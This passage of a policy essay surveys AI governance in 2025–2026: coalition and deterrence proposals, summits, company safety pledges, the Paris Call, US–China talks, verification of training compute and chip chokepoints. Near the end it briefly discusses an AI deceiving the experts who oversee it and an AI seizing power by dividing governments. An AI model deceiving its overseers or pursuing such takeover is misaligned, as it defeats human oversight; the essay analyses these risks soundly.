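Jordan Ryan (2026), writing for the Toda Peace Institute in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, accepts the domestic half of the plan but rejects the international half. He points out that an engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, that the risky sites inspectors need to see may lie outside them, and that states have less reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. He would rather start a UN process on verification now, give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards, and let a body broader than any one coalition certify the most dangerous systems.

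Ryan makes a good point about inspection, since a coalition of democracies would have no inspectors in Chinese data centres. His main precedent, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is less helpful. He cites it as a system built for rivals as well as friends, but it left the five nuclear powers with their weapons and owed much of its success to American pressure on allies. A UN body with power over American companies would need American consent.

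Amodei's plan avoids that difficulty, but the United States would be by far the strongest member of the coalition, and its partners would depend on it for chips and models. Athens was in a similar position among its Greek allies after the defeat of Persia, and it came to dominate them. Ryan does not discuss this problem.

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori and colleagues (2025) propose the reverse of Amodei's coalition, in which middle powers would band together to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Members would start with trade measures against countries outside the agreement, such as export controls on AI hardware, then impose broad sanctions on any state that pressed ahead. As a last resort, they would treat the attempt as aggression that justifies self-defence. Each new member would make the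 sanctions more painful for countries still outside, giving them more reason to join.

This is the coalition proposal closest to classical balancing. The coalition would have some leverage, because the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips is Dutch, and South Korean firms dominate the market for the memory that AI chips use. But many of the proposed members rely on American troops for their defence, and the United States can offer any of them better access to chips and models if it stays out. Wilkinson and colleagues found that middle powers were mostly seeking such access. Britain's government, for instance, promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment.

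### Slowing down, or threatening sabotage

Companies could also restrain themselves. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei proposed that American law require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

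An executive who wants a slowdown has reason to ask for a law. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and competition law makes firms wary of agreeing among themselves to hold back products.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on deterrence instead of agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a monopoly on superintelligence would create an extreme commitment problem, because the state holding it could not credibly promise not to use it against others. A state that sees a rival approaching a monopoly therefore has a reason to act first. It might begin by spying, then hack the rival's training runs, and finally bomb its data centres. If every government expects this, none will try to gain a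 monopoly. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They think this situation already exists and want to make it safer. They propose that states say in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

One state with good hackers can carry out this kind of deterrent threat without a coalition, which is a large advantage over every other proposal here. But AI improves a little at a time, and no single step crosses the line as unmistakably as a nuclear attack does. A government that is unsure where the line is may wait too long, much as a ruler's allies may wait while he replaces one general after another. It may also strike too early and start the war that the doctrine was meant to prevent. Sabotage would delay the rival, but its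 researchers would still know how to start again.

### Summits since 2023

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to continue discussions but accepted no limits on AI.

In Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies by the next summit, and four more joined later. Each agreed to define the level of risk it considered intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

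At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration, which was again voluntary.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. In February 2026 it approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Large majorities of states can therefore create institutions to study AI over American objections, though they have not tried to limit American companies this way.

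The summits have brought the two leading states into the same talks, which is an achievement. Both states signed only texts that required very little of them, which is the usual pattern when consensus includes a strong party.

### What companies have done with their promises

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier AI. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so almost a year after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had not published the policies they promised.

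Companies did about as well on an earlier set of promises, which the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. The average for protecting the data that make up a trained model from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security that they do not describe publicly, so the scores measure openness as well as conduct.

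On 29 September 2026, Trump obtained a new promise from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting at the White House (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess them, and to create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

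Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Magna Carta, by contrast, gave its committee of barons the right to seize the king's castles. The accord's text leaves open turning its steps into law "over time", and Amodei told reporters on the day of the accord that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

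The accord includes more of the leading American developers than the later Paris Call. Outside auditors could also matter if they are competent and free to report bad news, but they report to a committee of the company's board, whose members answer to shareholders. The American government has stronger powers when it chooses to use them. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models.

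### Six weeks' delay

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would help nobody while its competitors continued.

On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making sure a model does what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller experiments continued. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on AI capabilities.

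The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of training delay.

A hypothetical example shows how the gain could be so small. Suppose Anthropic would have reached a dangerous capability on day 300 and its closest rival on day 303. If only Anthropic waits 42 days, the rival gets there first, and the capability arrives three days later than it would have. If both wait 42 days, it arrives 42 days later. If the rival was already ahead, Anthropic's delay gains nothing.

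The estimate therefore reflects the number of competitors more than Anthropic's sincerity. One of the leading developers made a real sacrifice by delaying, and the delay may have other benefits, such as a safer model or an example for others to follow. As a way to slow the whole field, though, it mainly shows why the companies would have to act together.

### The Paris Call

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered a mixed group of governments and companies in Paris on 9 November 2026. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four signatories from civil society, and notes that others could still join. By the next day Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had been added, and the Japanese company Sakana AI no longer appeared, as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows.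 That list reads:

- **States:** Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The United States, China, Germany and India did not sign. Neither did Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI, all of which had signed at the White House six weeks earlier.

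The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promised to have a way to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These promises are more concrete than anything in the Bletchley declaration.

Much of the rest of the declaration requires very little. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". On reporting incidents, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration has no deadlines, no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking it. Governments also published different wordings, as the version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety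 and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities and the Canadian version leaves it out.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement. That complaint seems fair, but the signatories include several states that a coalition of middle powers would need, such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose chip-equipment makers give them leverage. They used none of it in Paris, and two of the most important American developers signed willingly because nobody threatened them.

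### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their existing trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

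The next round was due in November, but neither government seems to have announced that it took place. On 11 November, more than six weeks after the two governments agreed to the warning channel, Bessent still spoke of it as something he hoped to build.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again asked for cooperation on safety and Trump again rejected global regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

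This understanding goes further than the one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding will work. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or only approves a plan that software has drawn up and will carry out. Each army would probably want a person to authorise a major attack anyway, so the promise may not constrain either of them much.

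The United States and China kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal would test the détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

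The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and nine years before they first limited their missiles. A channel for AI incidents could be a similar first step, but a hotline does not by itself lead to limits.

### Which commitments bind the leaders

| Commitment | Binding? | Leading actors included | Leading actors outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | United States, China | The companies |
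| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | No | Most leading American developers | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | On states that ratify it | The United States has signed | China |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Companies that offer models in the EU | Military uses everywhere |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Yes | Large developers that operate there | Governments |
| White House commitment, 2026 | No | Six American companies | Every Chinese company, Microsoft |
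| Paris Call, 2026 | No | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | No | United States, China | The companies |

No international agreement in the table binds both the United States and China. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest in form, but it concerns human rights and democracy, lets states exempt national security, and would bind the United States only if it ratifies.

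The rules with real penalties are laws that individual jurisdictions imposed. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its rules on safety plans and incident reports. The leading companies are subject to these laws because they want European customers and have offices in California. Medieval rulers similarly protected merchants because they wanted the trade.

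Controlling access to a market gives regulators only limited power over AI developers. A developer can keep its most dangerous model for internal use or refuse to sell in Europe. The Trump administration has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI. Neither law restrains a government that builds AI for its own armed forces.

### Chatham House on the deadlock

In a March 2026 paper, Wilkinson and colleagues blame this result on four barriers. They argue that better summits or clearer principles would not remove these barriers, because the main players want incompatible things.

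The United States and China are rivals that each see AI as a way to extend their power, and neither will accept outside inspection, as Leicht also argued. Middle powers and developing countries want access to the technology, so most avoid offending the states that can supply it.

International institutions are also weak because they can impose few penalties and have too little technical knowledge. The EU hoped that other countries would copy its rules, but many that might have done so have looked elsewhere for a model.

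Companies spend far more on AI than governments spend on overseeing it. Industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Regulators therefore depend on companies to tell them what the models can do.

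Governments and the public increasingly disagree about basic facts and about which experts to trust. Without some shared estimate of the risk, states cannot settle what an agreement should prevent or whether anyone has broken it.

Parts of this diagnosis soon became outdated. In March, Chatham House said that discussions on global AI governance were at a standstill and that AI was a peripheral concern for decision-makers. Within nine months, the American government had ordered a company to suspend its models, and the presidents of the United States and China had discussed AI at two meetings. The central claim has held up better, because none of this activity produced an enforceable international limit. According to the paper, only a crisis might produce one.

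Another weakness of this explanation is that all four barriers exist at once, so the record is not enough to determine which matters most. If rivalry is the main obstacle, better-funded regulators will not produce a treaty. But convincing evidence of danger could change governments' minds, even while they remain rivals, if disagreement about the risk matters more.

### Three years is a short time

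Early December 2026 is only 37 months after the Bletchley summit. In August 1948, three years after Hiroshima, the superpowers had not agreed on any limits on nuclear weapons, and the main proposal, the Baruch Plan, had failed. They did agree later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature twenty years after that date. The comparison is only partly comforting, because nobody knows whether governments will have as much time to agree on AI.

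Most of the commitments are also too new to have failed. In early December, the White House accord was less than ten weeks old and the Paris Call less than four. The incident channel has not yet had to handle a publicly known emergency. Companies have kept roughly half to 60% of their promises from 2023 and 2024, judged by what they publish, which is a rather generous measure. One cannot apply that rate to a treaty with inspectors and penalties, because no such treaty on frontier AI exists.

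The public record also leaves out some restraint. A company that decides against a risky training run, or a government that privately warns another, may leave no trace. But companies have a strong incentive to announce their good behaviour, and outsiders have no similar list of the times companies skipped precautions.

We can learn more from what governments and companies have refused than from what they have signed. The United States has repeatedly and publicly rejected global regulation, under an administration that was also willing to talk to China. China has asked for cooperation on safety but has not offered inspectors access to its own laboratories. Anthropic delayed one training run but not all its research. Each has shown how much it will give up without pressure from a coalition or a major disaster. A harder test will come if an auditor finds, just before a profitable release, that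 a company's controls have failed, or if one government has to warn the other about an accident it would rather hide.

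## Whether the historical conditions hold for AI

No agreement on AI has faced a test like that yet, so forecasters have to compare the conditions for AI with those under which earlier coalitions worked or failed.

### Time to recover from a defeat

Austria lost four wars to France between 1797 and 1809 but still had an army to send against Napoleon in 1813. Coalitions that formed late have often won because states defeated in earlier wars kept enough strength to fight again. Qin's rivals no longer had that chance once Qin held about half the territory in their system.

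Some writers expect a lead in AI to become irreversible much faster than Qin's did. AI already does some of the work of AI research. If it did nearly all of it, each model would help design a better one, and progress could speed up sharply without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. The leader's progress would speed up first, and it could use its AI to break into rivals' networks, design weapons and plan several moves ahead. By the time its rivals agreed to stop it, they might be too weak to do so even together.

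The best evidence against this is that rivals have so far followed the leaders closely. The strongest openly available models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. Developers can narrow the gap by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They also need less computing power each year to reach a given level. The research group Epoch AI, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the reduction at about sixfold a year. A post from MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), considered only the models that had reached each level with the least computing power, and found a 16- to 60-fold reduction a year between 2023 and 2025.

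A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in about 15 months at Epoch AI's rate, or in seven to ten months at MIRI's. This assumes that the follower learns the new methods or reinvents them, which history suggests it would. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos.

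A follower only months behind the leader may still be much weaker. If abilities double every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as strong as the follower. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as strong.

People disagree about whether progress will accelerate that much. Many new methods help only in very large training runs, so some past software gains may have come from adding chips, and such gains would shrink if the number of chips stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks it makes little difference. He guesses that companies measure their software progress every few months, and their computing power grows too little in that time to inflate the measurements much. He would like companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

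The public figures are hard to interpret. METR estimates that one measure of OpenAI's models has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Tests of the models' capabilities show no such jump. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models may understate the lead. The closeness of rivals is good evidence that nobody has an irreversible lead today, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did most of the research.

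### A threat that crosses no border

European great powers tended to form coalitions against the state with the largest army, but seldom against the state with the largest navy. So far, governments have responded to AI more as they did to navies. A company in California that trains a better model does not occupy anyone's territory, and it will sell foreigners access to the model.

Leicht thinks most governments did not see what was at stake. In its last weeks, the Biden administration sorted the world into three tiers for access to advanced American chips. It put India in the middle tier and placed some European Union members in a higher tier than others. Leicht would have expected threats, counter-offers and urgent summits, but saw very little reaction. The example is weaker than it looks, because a new president was about to take office and governments had good reason to wait and see what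 he would do. He withdrew the scheme within four months.

Since then, many states have moved closer to the leader. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an American-led grouping called Pax Silica, whose members cooperate to secure supply chains and economic advantage and make little pretence of sharing democratic principles. Trading states made the same choice when they relied on the British navy to keep the sea lanes open. This choice is sensible as long as the leader mainly wants customers. If AI later lets the leader disable another country's defences, the threat will be closer to that of an army, but other countries will not get the weeks of warning that mobilisation used to give.

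Outsiders also have trouble seeing how far ahead anyone is. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

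This uncertainty could seriously harm a coalition. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that knew the threshold for disaster usually avoided it, while groups that knew only a wide range for the threshold always failed. Governments that cannot tell whether an irreversible lead is one year away or ten are like the groups that failed. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power, with outside evaluators working inside the company. Such figures could help states act together even if the news was bad.

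### What inspectors could check

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from seismologists. Each government had made a political judgment about how much doubt it could tolerate. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

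AI training is easier to find than germ weapons were. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 29,000 of these chips busy for 100 days, in a data centre that draws about 40 megawatts. Satellites can find a data centre that size, and an agreement could require its owner to hand over records of what the chips did.

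Several groups have studied what else inspectors might use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that confirms how a developer has used it, and protection for employees who report violations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Verifying some agreements would need only existing hardware, while verifying others would need a large investment in new equipment.

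Much of this equipment is not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run for permitted work. A strict agreement would thus be easier to check than a lenient one, but far more expensive, since businesses and hospitals use the same chips.

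Whoever inspects a training run may learn how to copy it, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Cryptography might help. Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that a developer can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model or its data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats such proofs as one approach alongside human oversight and infrastructure monitoring. Another option is to involve a third country that both sides trust, and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests Australia for this role.

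Daley doubts that technology will remove the difficulty. Better AI tools for analysing the records would catch more cheating, but they would also extract more secrets from the same records. And verification cannot give states a reason to hold back. He considers a modest deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Each might accept it to avoid surprises, as long as neither expects a small lead to last. An agreement is most urgent when the leading state expects its lead to become permanent, but that state then has no reason to warn its rival and is least willing to sign.

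Governments have often made arms control agreements without inspectors even when they could have included them. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of these agreements have no oversight, and called this a political choice.

### When progress comes from algorithms

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, Radar Digital reported. Kaplan credits better algorithms, and considers computing power a poor guide to what a model can do. These points weaken the case for counting chips.

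MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would limit AI training runs to 10²⁴ operations. How long this would prevent anyone from training a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the limit, depends on how quickly training algorithms become more efficient.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Source of the rate | Time until the model fits under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
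| 6 times | Epoch AI | 31 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, lower figure | 20 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, higher figure | 14 months |

By then the run would need only about 290 H100s for 100 days. They would fit in one large room, and satellite images would not reveal them.

The draft treaty's ban on some research should slow the fall, but research is much harder to monitor than data centres because people can carry ideas in their heads. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose instead that experts lower the ceiling whenever tests show that developers can do more with less computing power. Each reduction would bring more sites, including smaller ones, under inspection.

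How bad the news is depends on the word "most". On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) took Kaplan's figures as a serious blow to treaties based on computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the company's strongest models may have used more. If one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations and a large data centre. Nesov's numbers are guesses, but his reasoning is sound for the next year or so. After that, further gains in efficiency will lower the computing power needed to match such a model, which weakens his argument.

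A cap on computing would also block some of the gains from better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the transformer, the design behind current language models, made large training runs 10 to 50 times more efficient, while some other inventions that depend on scale did nothing or even hurt in small runs. Yet the same article describes DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained under American export controls with about 2.8 million chip-hours, equal to some 1,200 chips running for 100 days.

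An agreement could limit something other than computing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would cross each limit only once they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A limit on loss alone might lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could make their models less safe. Kaplan prefers combining tests of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring and how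 much of the research AI is doing.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing what companies use their chips for. Each company would log every job, and auditors would work out what share of computing went to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

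These alternatives track capability more closely than counting chips does, but they require outsiders to look inside the companies, which could expose secrets. Verification is therefore still possible as algorithms get faster, but it relies less on watching buildings from above, which governments accept most easily, and more on inside access, which they have usually refused.

### Who holds the chokepoints

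Weaker states may not need inspectors if they can withhold something the leaders need. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the AI contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy, and that arms control was never designed for this. Several of these inputs come from a few places.

| Input | Main holder outside the United States | What limits its use as a weapon |
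|---|---|---|
| Machines that print advanced chips | Netherlands | They contain American parts |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | Taiwan | Taiwan relies on American arms against China |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | An American firm also makes it, and American troops defend the country |
| Chemicals for chip-making | Japan | Japan also relies on American protection |
| Refined rare earths | China | Other countries are building their own refineries |
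| Customers | European Union | Europeans would lose access to the best models |
| Electricity and capital for data centres | Gulf monarchies | Other regions can supply both |
| Researchers | China, India, Europe | People can emigrate |

In the example of six states facing a hegemon, each state added only a little to the total strength, whereas one holder of a chokepoint can do great damage. A small coalition might therefore be enough, but the holder would face retaliation alone. The damage might also be slow. If the Netherlands stopped selling its chipmaking machines, the chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working, much as Italy could have fought on for months from its stocks of oil. Refusing to repair the machines already in chip factories would do damage sooner.

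In practice, the strongest state has used these chokepoints the most. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let an export licence for one of the most advanced machines lapse in 2019, before the machine had shipped to its Chinese buyer, and Japan restricted its own exports in 2023. The United States gave way most clearly after China announced sweeping controls on rare earths in October 2025. Within weeks, Washington suspended a new export rule in return for a one-year suspension of the Chinese controls. But China is itself a great power, and the trade concession it won did not limit anyone's AI.

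Leicht writes that middle powers have no leverage over the leading AI powers and know less about AI. He adds that the leading powers would see any attempt to restrain them as a ploy to catch up. He is wrong about the leverage, at least for the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. But these three would probably use their leverage against Washington only if they feared American AI more than losing American protection.

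### A company, a state or an AI

If a company holds the dangerous power, the precedents are fairly encouraging, because states have broken up or regulated companies that were stronger than all their rivals. The American order that made Anthropic suspend its best models in June shows that a government can act within days. But in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can write rules. A government also has to want to restrain a company that its own armed forces may depend on.

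If a state holds the concentrated power, the relevant record is that of the League and the UN, which is much worse. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) points out that the nuclear order rested on American-led alliances, export controls and treaties, while AI is arriving as that order weakens. The United States, which did much to enforce that order, would be one of the states others wanted to restrain on AI.

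AI could also protect a ruler from his own side. Insiders bring down most of the dictators who fall, and they can do so because dictators need soldiers and officials. If AI did most of the work of those soldiers and officials, a ruler would have fewer people to fear. This would weaken coalitions of insiders, which have the best record against dictators, and foreign states would have little chance of making up for it.

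In all of the historical cases, the stronger party was human. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. People have to understand a ruler's reasons to challenge them, and judge his record to decide whether to keep him. Rost imagines an institution that gives a superintelligent AI limited authority, and applies six tests to it, such as whether people could hold the AI to account or shut it down. Rost concludes that the institution fails four of them. Better institutions might repair two of these failures, but people would still be unable to understand the AI's reasons and would be permanently at its mercy.

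Rost also expects separate checks to fail together. Suppose a parliament, a court and a regulator would each miss a given abuse 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. But if all three rely on the same experts to understand the AI, and the AI deceives those experts 20% of the time, all three miss the abuse 20% of the time.

Rost's case starts with people handing over authority, whereas Miller fears an AI that takes it. An AI that tried to seize power would at first need data centres, electricity and people to maintain them, so humans would have some leverage. But it could try to divide governments, as Qin did, by offering each an advantage over the others. There is almost no historical evidence on whether a coalition would form in that short early period.

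### Waiting for a shock

Wilkinson and colleagues, like Leicht, expect serious agreement only after a shock. They explain that a visible disaster draws attention, weakens those who could block action and lets leaders decide quickly, but only until attention shifts. What governments achieve in that time depends on whether they treat the event as a common danger, whether someone has the accepted authority to act, whether channels for cooperation already exist, and whether the main parties' interests align.

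They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance and agree on limits that nobody may cross. Chatham House adds that existing bodies could act without a new consensus. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to a market panic caused by AI. Leicht wants short, separable proposals that exhausted leaders could adopt at two in the morning. He warns that improvised settlements can do lasting harm, as he thinks the Treaty of Versailles did.

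The atomic bomb was a great shock, and it had mixed effects on international cooperation. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe found the bomb led people between 1944 and 1951 to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including international ownership of atomic energy. None of these proposals succeeded. The shock made governments willing to discuss giving up the bomb, but it also convinced Stalin that he needed one.

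A shock may also come too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alarming AI incidents happen at random about once every two years, and that governments need a year after one to reach agreement. If a lead becomes irreversible in three years, the chance that an incident comes soon enough is about 63%. If it becomes irreversible in 18 months, the chance falls to 22%. Preparing helps by shortening the year of negotiation, which is the part governments control.

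The kind of shock also affects whether governments can negotiate afterward. Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis did enormous damage but did not let anyone dominate the rest, so governments could still negotiate. If the first unmistakable sign of danger from AI is that one party has gained control, it may be too late to do so. A smaller accident beforehand would be more useful as a warning, but nobody can count on one.

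### How far the analogies go

Critics of the nuclear comparison, whose objections Hatz collects, would reject much of this reasoning. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that software is easy to copy and hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that progress is very fast. Governments agreed after Hiroshima that the bomb was dangerous, but they do not agree about AI. The popular comparison between AI chips and uranium is also imperfect, because chips give off no radiation and a thief who copies a finished model needs far fewer chips than its developer did.

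Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, gives reason to avoid plans like Baruch's that would lock in one country's lead, and shows that governments have taken radical proposals seriously. It also helps to know when a nuclear policy would clearly fail for AI.

This defence is a little too easy, because if likeness and difference both count in favour of an analogy, nothing can count against it. Schroeder makes a similar complaint about theories that fit every kind of behaviour. Hatz's sample also favours the comparison. The review included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, and it left out those that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case in any depth. It therefore probably underrepresents people who think the comparison is worthless, since they seldom write such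 case studies.

Zaidi and Dafoe raise the more basic difficulty that nuclear weapons are a single case. We cannot rerun 1946 with a different American negotiator to see whether the Baruch Plan could have succeeded. A wider range of cases reduces this problem, and some findings depend less on the technology than others. Free riding, bribery and broken promises troubled coalitions armed with bronze swords and with missiles, so AI is unlikely to end them. Past success rates are a much weaker guide to AI, because they depended on how quickly armies moved, how much conquerors could absorb and how long the losers had to recover.

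The objection that AI is too different from past cases also applies to sceptics who argue that coalitions will fail because they always have. Anyone who thinks AI is too different for the Non-Proliferation Treaty to offer hope has to explain why the cases of Cortés and Napoleon are still grounds for pessimism.
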